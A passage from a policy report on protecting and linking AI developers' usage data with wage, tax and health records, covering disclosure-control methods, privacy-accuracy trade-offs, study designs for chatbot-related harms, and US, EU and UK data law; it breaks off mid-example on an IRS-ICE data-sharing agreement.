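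Economists also can't tell from shares whether the amount of use rose or fell. An index that starts at 100 would show those changes, but it can also reveal business information. Suppose the index rises by 35 percent while B's use stays at 30, and B learns from its two rivals' announcements that both grew by half. B can then calculate that its rivals' combined use started at 70.

Wider cells help when different firms dominate different places. For example, the agency could merge a county where one hospital has most of the jobs with a neighbouring county that has a large factory. Some agencies merge areas automatically. *Flexible Approach for Statistical Disclosure Control in Geospatial Data* (2024) describes maps of farm statistics in which any square with fewer than ten farms grows until it passes the tests. Users then can't see differences between places inside the larger square.

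Merging places does much less to protect AI developers, because the same few companies may lead everywhere. If usage of the three developers' systems across a whole region were 600, 300 and 100, the total would fail the p-percent rule just as the city's total did. The agency would need a cell in which smaller developers had a larger share, and such a cell might not exist in any state.

Delaying publication makes the figures less valuable to a rival, though B could still do the same calculation. After a year, B would learn roughly how much business A used to have. A year's delay would seriously hamper officials watching for sudden job losses. A five-month delay, however, would hardly hold up a linked table, because the wage figures take about that long to appear anyway.

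### What agencies do now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics protects its quarterly count of jobs and wages by withholding figures. Webb and colleagues report that the bureau withholds over 60 percent of roughly 3.6 million cells. It first withholds cells that fail a test such as the p-percent rule, then withholds others so that readers can't calculate the missing figures by subtracting published ones from totals.

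The second step can remove more figures than people expect. In a small example from Webb and colleagues, five businesses operate in three counties and three industries. One is the only business in its county and the only one in its industry, so the agency has to withhold the totals for that county and that industry. To prevent people from working out those totals by subtraction, it also withholds the overall total and one other county's total, which leaves three of the original seven figures.

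Even these losses don't guarantee secrecy. Each state owns its wage data and can publish its own tables, so a new release from Pennsylvania could help someone uncover a withheld figure about a business in New York. The method protects against addition, subtraction and multiplication by fixed numbers, but not against more sophisticated statistical estimates, so the bureau keeps its value of *p* secret. It also avoids publishing some new statistics from these records, such as a table of wages by level of AI use would be, because it can't tell what they would expose in the old ones.

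Adding noise to the data would let agencies publish more of it. EIG's *A new threat to economic data*, by a former Census Bureau economist, points out that County Business Patterns, an annual count of jobs by industry and county, used noise to publish local detail, and that this detail may now be merged into state totals. EIG expects the resulting errors to be small. But Webb and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that a similar method, applied to the wage data, gave small cells too little protection and distorted large totals.

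The Commerce Department has banned noise, and the Census Bureau is still looking for an alternative for County Business Patterns. Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already relied on withholding figures and won't change. Outside researchers at its secure data centres may still use noise in their own reports, with a disclaimer, so an economist could perhaps publish a local result that the Census Bureau could not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics belongs to a different department, and APDU notes that the ban covers only the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

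### Why hiding a whole firm takes so much noise

Differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 hides one worker in a count of jobs by adding random error with an average size of 1. This protects the worker but not the employer, because a warehouse with 5,000 staff might be reported as having 5,001.

Hiding the warehouse completely requires enough noise to mask the largest employer that could be in the data. If that employer has 36,000 staff, the average error at the same epsilon is 36,000, even in a cell with only 800 workers.

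Limiting how much each firm contributes to a total reduces the noise but can make the total too low. Seeman, Sexton and Pujol (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, give an example of four retailers with 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees. If the agency counts up to 1,000 employees per firm, the average error at an epsilon of 1 is about as large as the true total of 1,020. If it counts at most 10 per firm, the noise is small, but the total before noise is only 30.

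Haney and colleagues looked for a middle way in 2017, using Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. As Schmutte (2020), in *Formal Privacy in Census Data*, explains, hiding one worker failed to conceal an employer's size, while hiding a whole employer gave "atrocious" quality. Their solution leaves an employer's existence and rough size public and hides its exact size. An outsider must find it hard to distinguish a firm with *x* workers from one with up to

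$$\max\big((1+\alpha)x,\;x+1\big)$$

workers, where α sets the width of the range. If α is 0.1, the warehouse with 5,000 staff must look much like one with 5,500, and a shop with three staff must look much like one with four. The noise can then be roughly in proportion to 500 workers instead of 36,000.

Haney and colleagues tested their methods on 11 million jobs at 527,000 employers. At an epsilon of 1 or more, the errors were similar to those of the Bureau's existing system and sometimes smaller. Some of the more complex tables were less accurate, so the methods would not work for every detailed breakdown that researchers studying AI might want.

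Seeman and colleagues offer a different compromise, which gives larger firms weaker protection. The agency splits each large employer into pieces before adding noise. If each piece has 50 workers and an epsilon of 1, the retailer with 1,000 staff becomes 20 pieces with a total epsilon of 20. This does almost nothing to hide the retailer's existence, but the average error falls to about 50, and a rival would still struggle to tell 1,000 staff from 950.

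Webb and colleagues object that officials may find it hard to defend a policy that openly gives some firms weaker guarantees. They would instead hide every firm's figure within a range that grows with the square root of its size. The table compares this with a fixed range of 10 percent.

| True number of staff | Range under a fixed 10 percent | Range under the square-root method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1.5 to 5 |
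| 100 | 90 to 110 | 90 to 110 |
| 36,000 | 32,400 to 39,600 | 35,811 to 36,190 |

A fixed percentage gives the smallest firm no real protection and hides far more than necessary about the largest, Disneyland, which already publishes its headcount to the nearest thousand. The square-root method better matches what outsiders can already find out.

The researchers tried the method on real wage-record data from one unnamed state. Job counts for all but the smallest groups were within 3 percent of the true numbers, and the better of two versions put the state total 118 jobs too low. The county results, however, were 4,331 jobs too low on average, which is hard to reconcile with such a small error for the whole state.

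For the three developers, hiding A's use to within about 10 percent would require an average error of roughly 6 on the total of 100. Hiding whether A took part at all would require an error of at least 60, which would be pointless because everyone knows that A sells AI.

### Adding developers' figures in secret

Developers may not trust an agency, or each other, with their exact figures. Secure multiparty computation could produce the total of 100 without revealing the developers' individual figures of 60, 30 and 10. The Boston pay study used this method to add up employers' payrolls.

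The total would still fail the p-percent rule, because B could subtract its own 30. The software would have to test each total before releasing it, and either withhold those that fail or add noise to them. The noise shouldn't come from the developers alone, since each could subtract its own part.

Collusion is a bigger danger with so few participants. If B and C pooled their figures, they could subtract their combined 40 from the total and learn A's exact use. Boston's minimum of five companies would help, but it could rule out most tables of AI use.

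As in the Boston and Estonian studies, errors in the hidden figures would be hard to find. If developer A submitted counts of messages while B and C submitted counts of conversations, the total would be meaningless but still look plausible. An accountant who used all three services would be counted three times in a total of users, so adding amounts of use would be safer. An auditor could check each developer's count separately before the developer submitted it.

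### When secrecy blocks checking

A company can use commercial secrecy to avoid embarrassment as well as to protect itself from competitors. If a developer alone decides what is secret, it can withhold a figure because it shows falling use or a badly drawn sample, and outsiders can't tell which. Secrecy about methods also made it harder to notice that users were missing from Facebook's data. OpenAI reports its business growth without a baseline, which protects its sales data but prevents readers from judging whether the growth is important.

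American law gives companies a lot of room to keep such figures private. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper that had asked the Department of Agriculture for each shop's annual food-stamp sales. The court decided that the government may withhold commercial information if the owner keeps it private and supplied it under a promise of privacy, even without proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer that gave usage figures to a federal agency on those terms could probably rely on the same rule to oppose a journalist's request for them.

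Developers have reasonable grounds for not wanting to publish local breakdowns. Once a breakdown has shown rivals where a company is selling, the company can't take the information back. A developer that published such figures while its competitors didn't would be the only one at a disadvantage. Its business customers may also have chosen it partly because it promised to keep their data confidential. As long as taking part is voluntary, a developer that fears exposure can refuse, which would leave researchers with even less data.

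The argument for withholding information is convincing for recent local sales but much weaker for methods. Sampling code, the definition of an active user and the list of excluded account types reveal little about any customer. An auditor bound to secrecy could check even raw counts without publishing them. A developer that wants to withhold a figure should have to identify it, state the harm it expects from disclosure and give a date when confidentiality will end, because a market share from three years ago rarely needs the same protection as last month's.

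## How much accuracy would protection cost a linked statistic?

Privacy noise would barely change an average that covers thousands of workers, but in a single city it could easily hide a realistic effect of AI on pay. Mistakes about who uses AI can distort results more than noise, because collecting more data does not reduce these mistakes. Harms that affect only a few people would mostly not appear in protected tables, so researchers need other ways to study them.

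### One city's bookkeepers

Suppose a statistical agency has matched 400 of a developer's users to the wage records of bookkeepers in Denver and wants to publish their average pay for one quarter. The true average is $15,000. If using AI had changed it by 2 percent, the effect would be $300.

Laplace noise must hide any one person's pay, so the agency needs a cap. It counts anyone who earned more than $50,000 in the quarter as having earned exactly $50,000. With an epsilon of 0.5, the noise on the total has a standard deviation, a common measure of typical error, of about $141,000. If the number of workers is already public, the typical error in the average, in dollars, is

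$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 50{,}000}{0.5\times 400}\approx 354.$$

That is more than the effect. In a smaller city with 40 matched bookkeepers, the typical error would be $3,536, nearly a quarter of their pay.

The analyst also needs a comparison group, whose average is also noisy. With 400 similar bookkeepers who don't use AI, the typical error in the difference between the two averages is $500. If the number of AI users is secret too, the agency has to use part of its epsilon to protect that number. Splitting the epsilon equally between the count and the total would raise the error in the AI users' average from $354 to about $740.

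The cap also adds error. If eight of the 400 earned $90,000 each, capping their pay at $50,000 would lower the average by $800. A cap of $25,000 would halve the noise but would apply to more people. The agency should choose the cap from public data, as the Census Bureau did for the pay bands in its graduate tables.

Choosing a different statistic can greatly reduce the error. Most people's pay changes little from one quarter to the next, so the agency could publish the average change in pay, counting any rise or fall of more than $5,000 as $5,000. One person could then alter the total by at most $10,000, and the typical error for 400 workers would be $71. The $5,000 cap would understate the harm to someone who lost their whole income, so the agency would also need to count people who had stopped earning, which would use more epsilon.

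In *A Practical Method to Reduce Privacy Loss when Disclosing Statistics*, Chetty and Friedman (2019) describe another option for small groups. They developed it for the Opportunity Atlas, a study of social mobility by neighbourhood. They measure how much one person could change each group's result in the real data, then scale the noise to the largest such change across all the groups. If no bookkeeper in any city earned more than $30,000, the noise would be roughly 40 percent smaller than with a $50,000 cap. But the method has no formal privacy guarantee, because the amount of noise depends on the confidential data.

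### What pooling restores

The error of $354 assumes that the agency uses its whole epsilon of 0.5 on one quarter. If that epsilon must cover four quarters and the privacy losses add up, each quarter gets 0.125 and the error rises to about $1,414. Combining cities or quarters restores much of the accuracy.

| What the agency publishes | Matched workers | Typical privacy error in average quarterly pay |
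|---|---|---|
| One city, one quarter | 400 | $354 |
| One small city, one quarter | 40 | $3,536 |
| One city, four separate quarters | 400 | $1,414 |
| One city, one average for the whole year | 400 | $354 |
| Ten cities separately, which a reader then averages | 4,000 | $112 |
| Ten cities pooled before adding noise | 4,000 | $35 |
| Ten cities pooled, four separate quarters | 4,000 | $141 |

Pooling the cities first is more accurate because the agency adds noise once instead of ten times. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, found a similar waste in the US national accounts. The Census Bureau protected its detailed business figures before the Bureau of Economic Analysis combined them. Letting the second agency combine the confidential figures and protecting only the final accounts would have improved both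 accuracy and privacy.

Pooling hides differences between cities. If pay rose by 2 percent in five cities and fell by 2 percent in the other five, the pooled average might not change.

Averages vary by chance even without privacy noise. Suppose bookkeepers' quarterly pay has a standard deviation of $8,000. The average for 400 of them would typically vary by $400 for reasons unrelated to AI, which is more than the privacy noise. Even without that noise, a study would need about 11,000 users and as many non-users to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $300 difference at the usual significance level. At that size, the noise would add a typical error of only about $18. At an epsilon of 0.5, a large national study would therefore lose little accuracy, but a table for every small city would be nearly useless.

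### If the agency cannot add noise

The Commerce Department's order would stop the Census Bureau from adding noise to a new table like this one. The bureau may still use internal files that already contain noise, provided it adds no more. Otherwise, it would probably have to round the average or combine cities.

Rounding the Denver average to the nearest $500 gives a typical error of $144, less than half the error from adding noise. A reader who knew the other 399 people's pay would usually learn little about the last person's, because the total could still fall anywhere within a $200,000 range. But a $300 change in average pay would appear as either no change or a $500 change, and rounding provides no privacy guarantee.

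Privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that adding noise preserves more useful detail than rounding or withholding data at the same level of privacy. He predicts that a ban on noise will make future releases either useless or very unsafe. That is a reasonable fear for thousands of overlapping local tables, but too pessimistic for a few rounded national averages. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) describes the effect more carefully, saying that the loss of usefulness from giving up noise takes the form of larger geographic areas and missing tables.

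### Recording the wrong people as users

Suppose 10 percent of the people recorded as AI users don't really use it, perhaps because they opened an account and forgot about it or because the agency matched the wrong person. Another 30 percent of recorded non-users do use AI, through an employer's account or another company's product. If AI raises pay by $300, the recorded users' average includes 90 percent of that gain and the recorded non-users' average includes 30 percent. The measured difference is therefore

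$$(0.9-0.3)\times 300=180$$

dollars, or 60 percent of the true effect. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 31,000 people in each group instead of 11,000.

Using one developer's data makes the problem worse, because its list of non-users includes its rivals' customers. Suppose Denver has 1,600 bookkeepers and the developer correctly identifies 400 of them as users. If 1,000 of the bookkeepers use AI, then half of the 1,200 recorded non-users use a rival product, and the measured effect falls from $300 to $150. If AI use later spreads to 1,480 bookkeepers while the developer keeps the same 400 customers, 90 percent of the recorded non-users are users. The measured effect then falls to $30, and an analyst could easily conclude that AI no longer affects pay.

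A survey can help correct this. If the agency asks a random sample of both groups about their real AI use and finds the 10 and 30 percent error rates, it can divide the measured $180 by 0.6 to recover the $300. The division also magnifies any other error in the estimate, so a $100 error becomes $167.

This correction works only if the people in the wrong group are otherwise typical. Suppose the hidden users mostly work for large firms that buy AI for their staff, and that these firms pay $2,000 more per quarter for reasons unrelated to AI. The recorded non-users would then earn $420 more than the recorded users, and AI would appear to reduce pay even though it had raised pay.

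### People missing from the linked file

Failed matches can cause larger errors than privacy noise. Suppose the Denver agency matched only 400 of 500 AI-using bookkeepers. If those 400 earned an average of $15,000 and the 100 it missed earned an average of $12,000, the published average would be $600 too high. The missed bookkeepers might well be lower paid, since someone who has lost a job or moved may have an out-of-date address. Adding more cities would not reduce this error if the same kinds of people were missing everywhere.

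Coverage in Washington State's linked records varied widely by source. Pelletier and Romich found 76 percent of workers in the driving licence files, 54 percent in the voter files and 42 percent in the public assistance files. Compared with a similar Census Bureau survey, the final dataset had more people earning under $10,000 a year and fewer earning above that.

The Washington project also shows that accurate totals don't guarantee accurate individual records. When race was missing, Pelletier and Romich estimated it from a person's surname and neighbourhood. They tested the method on people whose race they already knew, and it correctly estimated that about 5 percent were Black. But it gave people recorded as Black an average probability of only 31 percent of being Black, while it gave people recorded as White an average probability of 87 percent of being White. An analyst who used these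 estimates to compare AI's effect on Black and White workers would put many of them in the wrong group.

Agencies can partly correct for missing people by giving more weight to those they matched. If young workers are half as likely as older ones to match, each matched young worker can count twice as much as each matched older one. Meyer and colleagues used similarly adjusted weights for the federal health survey because people whose records were suitable for linking differed from the rest. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as any higher rate of job loss among the missing young workers.

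Testing before the full match can prevent some failures. In the same project, a trial run with 10,000 records from each agency revealed data problems that the agencies could correct before processing the rest. Meyer and colleagues also advise agreeing on how to handle different versions of a name before turning names into codes.

Asking for consent can also skew the statistic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI users lose their jobs, and a quarter of them agree to have their records linked, compared with half of those who keep their jobs. The linked file will contain 25 people who lost jobs and 450 who did not, so the measured rate of job loss will be about 5 percent instead of 10. Strong privacy protection might persuade more people to take part. That could improve accuracy enough to justify the noise added to a table, but researchers would have to test this.

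### Harms that affect only a few people

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have linked a developer's usage logs to health, fraud or benefits records. The closest is a Danish study that searched the notes in nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' electronic records for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

PsyPost reports that the search also caught misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes separately and discussed any disagreements. They identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, including 11 whose delusions got worse.

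A minimum group size of 100 would have hidden this entire result. Noise with an epsilon of 0.5 would typically shift the count of 11 by about three, which readers could tolerate. But if an agency split the 38 cases by diagnosis, year and AI product, most cells would contain at most two people, and noise of that size would exceed the counts.

The 38 cases are a warning, but they don't show how common such harm is, because staff recorded chatbot use only when it came up and may have become more likely to mention it as they learnt about the risk. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, expects that many more cases went unnoticed. The researchers also stress that they did not show that chatbots caused the harm. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless describes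 chatbot use as having "directly led to" worsening conditions. Entries in such databases are best checked against the original studies.

Scanning all users automatically would have a different weakness, because most flags would be wrong if crises are rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are in a crisis, and software detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. That would produce about 10,000 false flags, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Linking all flagged users to medical records would expose thousands of people to find 90 real cases.

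Case reports are a better place to start. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes Østergaard's proposal that clinicians, with patients' consent, report cases in which delusions began or worsened alongside chatbot use. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several influences on a patient's condition and not the main cause, which a table could not have shown. The clinicians suggest asking patients which AI models they use, how often and why, which would also make medical records more useful for later research.

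Case reports cannot show how much AI raises the risk, because they leave out people who used AI without harm. Researchers could study that in a secure environment by comparing patients who had a crisis with similar patients who did not:

1. A health agency selects 200 patients who had a crisis and 400 similar patients who did not, and asks for permission to link their records.
2. The developers supply dates and amounts of use for those who agree, without the text of their conversations.
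3. Researchers compare use in the month before each crisis with use by the comparison patients over the same dates.
4. The environment releases one overall comparison and keeps the individual records inside.

If 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second had used a chatbot heavily, heavy use would clearly deserve further study. It might not be the cause, since people often behave differently as they become ill. The dates would at least show whether heavy use began before the first symptoms, which medical notes may not record.

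Fraud needs a different approach because the victim may never have used AI. Investigators would have to start with a confirmed case of fraud and ask developers about a suspect's account. That work should stay separate from the statistical file. Otherwise, users would have good reason to fear that agreeing to research could expose them to the police.

### Who should choose the level of privacy?

An agency can calculate how much error each epsilon causes, but that calculation doesn't determine which epsilon is best. Abowd and Schmutte treat the decision as a choice between two public goods, privacy and accuracy, because everyone can use the same published figures and everyone in the data has the same limit on their privacy loss. They argue that the agency should raise epsilon until the public would lose as much from a further loss of privacy as it would gain from the added accuracy.

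The same increase in epsilon improves accuracy much less when epsilon is already high. For the 400 bookkeepers, raising epsilon from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the typical error from $707 to $354. Raising it from 5 to 5.25 cuts the error by less than $2.

Abowd and Schmutte illustrate the choice between accuracy and privacy with federal money for disadvantaged pupils, which depends on how many eligible children live in each of about 13,000 school districts. Noise in those counts would send some money to the wrong districts. They value privacy at $1,400 per child for each unit of epsilon, a figure based on the cost of identity theft.

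| How they set epsilon | Epsilon | Typical funding error per district | Error per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on privacy and accuracy | 2.52 | $2,509 | About 70 cents |
| More weight on accuracy | 4.74 | $1,334 | About 38 cents |
| A value that privacy advocates might prefer | 0.1 | About $63,000 | About $18 |

By their formula, choosing 0.1 would mean giving privacy about 16,000 times as much weight as in the first row.

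The framework is useful, but these numbers should not guide a real decision. The example compares dollars of privacy harm with squared dollars of misdirected funding, so "equal weight" depends on the unit of money. The same calculation in cents would give an epsilon of about 11.7 instead of 2.52. Abowd and Schmutte present the example only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that there is almost no evidence on how much the public values accurate statistics.

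Ruggles, Fitch and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Privacy and Census Data*, argue that an agency cannot use epsilon to find the best balance between privacy and accuracy, because epsilon does not measure the risk of identifying someone. They also argue that census law forbids revealing who gave an answer, whereas differential privacy also hides characteristics that nobody could connect to a named person. They are right that epsilon does not measure the risk of identification, but it does limit how much a release can add to that risk. In linked data, the fact that a worker uses AI may itself be a secret.

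In *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system*, Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2022) accept the economic approach but want agencies to apply it more fully. An agency would have to list the research and decisions that noise would damage, estimate the harm from disclosure, and state how uncertain both assessments are. They also object that epsilon limits how much a snoop's knowledge can change, not the final risk. With an epsilon of 0.5, an employer who is 60 percent sure that a bookkeeper uses AI could become at most 71 percent sure, while one who starts at 0.1 percent could reach only about 0.16 percent.

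This is a good reason to test realistic attacks as well as report epsilon. Such testing is difficult because an agency cannot know what every employer already suspects.

Hotz and colleagues also criticise fixed privacy budgets, because the benefit of a new release may outweigh the privacy lost. If bookkeepers' pay suddenly fell after the agency had used up its budget, a fixed limit would prevent it from publishing the figures when officials most needed them. The agency could keep some epsilon in reserve for such cases, or let an accountable body raise the limit publicly, either of which would be better than ignoring the accumulated privacy loss.

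Experts may not agree on the right level of protection even with better evidence. Abowd said in the Oliver Wyman Forum's *How the US Census Is Balancing Data Needs and Privacy* that when the Census Bureau showed its scientific advisers a provisional system for the 2020 census, the advisers found the decision very hard and disagreed. The Data Foundation argues that accountable officials should decide how much risk is acceptable and statisticians should choose the method that loses the least accuracy at that risk. The Commerce Department's order made both decisions at once, without a public comment period.

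With linked AI data, the risk falls mainly on the users in the file, while everyone can benefit from knowing what AI does to jobs. Both users and workers who don't use AI should therefore have a say in the choice. The agency could illustrate the options by publishing trial tables from invented records before it links any real ones. For 400 bookkeepers, it could show that an epsilon of 0.1 gives a typical error of $1,768, while an epsilon of 2 gives $88 but lets a release multiply the odds of a correct guess by up to 7.4.

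## Who may lawfully join these data?

In the United States, a developer that sent a list of its users to a government agency for matching with wage records would have to comply with several laws and might need each user's consent. European statistics offices can order companies to supply usage tables, but usually not lists of users. Britain's statistics authority has broader powers. American law strictly limits the use of statistical records against the people they describe, but a recent case involving tax records shows that officials can break such limits long before a court stops them.

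### From the developer to the Census Bureau

Suppose a developer wants to send the Census Bureau the names and email addresses of its 200 accountancy users in Anchorage, so that the Bureau can match them to Alaska's wage records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may prohibit this. It bars companies that offer email or remote computing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to a government body. The exceptions include customer consent and emergencies, but not statistics. It is unclear whether a chatbot is such a service, so a cautious developer would ask for its users' consent first. Tables of totals would probably avoid this problem, because they aren't records about a particular customer.

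Title 13, the law that governs the Census Bureau, lets the Bureau acquire records from private companies for its own censuses and surveys. The Bureau may then use them only for statistics, may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, and may let only sworn staff see individual records. The Supreme Court enforced these limits in 1982, when it refused to let Denver and a New Jersey county see the Bureau's address lists, which they wanted in order to challenge their population counts.

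If the Bureau of Labor Statistics received the list instead, the main protection would be the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). It covers information that a federal agency collects under a promise of confidentiality and only for statistics. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* currently allows the agency to disclose identifiable records for non-statistical use only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. Under the Act, respondents include both the organisation that supplies the information and the people the information describes, so it is unclear whether a developer could consent for its users.

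The U.S. Congress's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002) forbids using the data for law enforcement, regulation or any other purpose that affects the rights or benefits of a particular respondent. It also forbids using them to answer freedom-of-information requests, which gives developers firmer protection than the *Argus Leader* ruling does. A statistical agency can appoint outside staff as its agents, under the same limits and criminal penalties as its own employees. One of the developer's engineers could therefore help the agency interpret the usage labels, but could not lawfully take the matched records back to the company.

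### The wage and tax records

Alaska controls the employment and wage data that AI usage records would be matched to. States must keep such data confidential to receive federal grants for running unemployment insurance, but they have a lot of discretion over which permitted uses to allow. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) places no restrictions on transfers to the Bureau of Labor Statistics under an agreement, though a state's own law still might. The Census Bureau depends on the agreements that states have signed with its LEHD programme, and some states might want to approve a new use involving AI accounts before it begins.

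Sending wage records to the developer would be much harder. Even with a worker's written consent, federal rules allow such releases only to provide a service the worker expects, or to run or evaluate a public programme. The developer should therefore send its list to the government, where the wage records should stay.

A study of freelancers would need tax records, because state wage files leave out the self-employed. Section 6103 of the tax code keeps these records confidential unless a listed exception applies. One exception lets the Census Bureau receive some tax information for statistical work. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally reviews research projects that use this information, so adding freelancers would mean that the IRS could also refuse the project.

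### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows organisations to use personal data only for the purposes they collected it for, or for compatible ones, a rule called purpose limitation. An accountant who gave an email address to open a chatbot account did not give it for labour research. But the GDPR treats later use for research or statistics as compatible if the organisation has safeguards, such as replacing names with codes and using no more data than it needs.

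The developer and the statistics office would each still need a legal basis for handling the data, such as consent or a public task set out in law. Labels that reveal users' health, religion or union membership need stronger grounds, usually explicit consent or a specific law. The developer could reduce the need for these grounds by sending only account identifiers and amounts of use. People can object to research on their data unless the research is necessary for a public-interest task, and national law can limit that right. For business accounts, the developer usually handles data on the employer's instructions, so it would also need the employer's agreement.

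The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024) lets a national statistics office, or the EU's own office, Eurostat, request privately held data free of charge if European statistics strictly require them. The office must also show either that it can't get the data another way or that reusing them would greatly reduce the burden on businesses. The office and the company then have three months to agree. If they don't, a national office can send a second, binding request, and Eurostat can order the company to comply within as little as 15 days.

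These requests should normally cover non-personal data. Offices can ask for personal data only in specific circumstances, and only for categories named in other legislation. Eurostat could therefore probably demand a quarterly table of ChatGPT users by occupation and region, but not their names. A developer might object that a survey could measure the same thing, and the law doesn't make clear whether that objection would succeed.

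The penalties are too small to deter a large developer. The European Commission can fine a company up to €25,000 for withholding data from Eurostat or supplying misleading figures, and up to €50,000 for a repeat offence within three years. Each country decides how to enforce its own statistics office's requests. Statistics offices also can't share the data outside the European statistical system without the company's agreement, so a developer could prevent independent economists from using the data.

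The Digital Services Act offers researchers a different route. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists annual independent audits and opening internal data to vetted researchers among the duties. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), and the duties begin in January 2027.

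Many ChatGPT conversations don't involve a web search, and it is unclear how far the rules cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI must assess the chat function as well, because it could count as a system related to the search engine. Companies whose chatbots haven't been designated, including smaller rivals, don't have to give vetted researchers access.

Even full access to ChatGPT's data would suit some studies better than others. Researchers can request data to study "systemic risks", which include threats to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. A study of chatbots and delusions would fit easily, but a study of accountants' pay would fit only if the researchers could present it as a question of fundamental rights. They would still need separate permission to use wage records.

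### The United Kingdom

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public bodies share records for research after removing details that identify people. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, must accredit the project, the researchers and any organisation that processes the data. This power could cover payroll tax records, but it doesn't apply to health and adult social care bodies, so a study of chatbots and psychiatric care would need another legal route.

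The same Act lets the Authority require businesses, except small ones, to supply information for official statistics, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Unlike the EU regulation, the power has no general preference for non-personal data, though data protection law still applies. In principle, the Authority could therefore order a developer to supply a user list and have its own statisticians match the list to payroll records. A company that keeps its records in California might challenge the order.

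British law offers weaker protection against later use than CIPSEA does. Under a 2007 statute, staff who unlawfully disclose personal information from official statistics can go to prison for up to two years. But the statute allows disclosure for criminal investigations and, in the interests of national security, to the intelligence services. It doesn't require the UK Statistics Authority to hand over records in these cases, so AI users would have to trust the Authority to refuse.

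### What users have agreed to

Developers' consumer privacy policies generally let them use personal data for research, share de-identified data and hand over records when the law requires it. An ordinary user probably wouldn't realize from this wording that research could include sending a user list to a statistical agency, though a developer could argue that it does. De-identifying the data wouldn't solve the problem, because California requires companies that rely on de-identification to promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and matching a user to their wage record would break that promise. If an American developer violated its own policy, the Federal Trade Commission could treat this as deception.

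There seems to be little direct evidence on whether users would expect their AI usage records to be linked with employment and wage data. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people judge the sharing of information by the norms of the setting where they gave it. Patients expect their doctor to tell a specialist about their drinking, but not to tell their employer. Workers probably know that the government has a record of their pay, but they are much less likely to expect it to learn that they use a chatbot, even if nobody passes on what they typed.

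Anthropic invites users to its economic survey through a banner in Claude or an email, and publishes people's de-identified responses only if they opt in. A developer could follow this example and add a separate question asking for permission to link the user's account to wage records, naming the agency, the period covered and the prohibited uses.

Asking people to opt in would overcome several legal obstacles, including the Stored Communications Act and the limits of the privacy policy. But it could bias the results, as in the earlier example of 1,000 AI users, where the 100 who lost their jobs were half as likely to agree as the others. An opt-out rule, under which the agency includes everyone who doesn't refuse, usually keeps more people in the data. The table adds this rule to the example, assuming 10 percent of those who lost their jobs and 5 percent of the others opt out.

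| Rule | People who lost jobs in the file | Others in the file | Measured rate of job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 25 | 450 | 5.3% |
| Opt-out | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| Everyone included | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Under an opt-out system, many people stay in only because they never saw the notice, and silence doesn't count as consent under the GDPR. Large numbers can also leave at once. In June 2021, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health data after publicity about a plan to collect family doctors' records, and the health service postponed the plan.

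Governments already include everyone without consent in wage records and the census, which supports doing the same when linking AI records. Accurate figures benefit the public, and the people whom AI harms most may be the least likely to answer an invitation. If the agency publishes only protected tables, the harm to each person should be small. These are good arguments for joining tables by occupation or region, as long as developers tell users. They are weaker for joining individual records, because AI records can show what someone does late at night, while a wage report contains a few facts that an employer must supply.

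A person-by-person study should therefore ask people to opt in, and the agency can reduce the resulting bias by starting with its own records, as Statistics Denmark did. Suppose it invites 1,000 bookkeepers from the wage file and 475 agree to link their AI accounts. The wage file later shows that 100 of the 1,000 lost their jobs, but only 25 of those 100 had agreed. Counting each of the 25 four times and each of the other 450 participants twice restores the true job-loss rate of 10 percent. The agency doesn't need to know whether the people who refused use AI. But the correction would fail to show AI's effect if, among those who lost jobs, heavy AI users were especially likely to refuse.

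### Could officials use the file against people?

Linked records would interest many officials besides statisticians. The rough location in AI usage records may be more recent than the address on a tax return. A tax inspector could look for people who write client invoices with a chatbot but report no income from self-employment. Police can already seek a suspect's AI records through the courts, but a linked file would let officials search the records of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything.

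The best recent evidence on this danger comes from an agreement that the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes what happened:

1. ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses.
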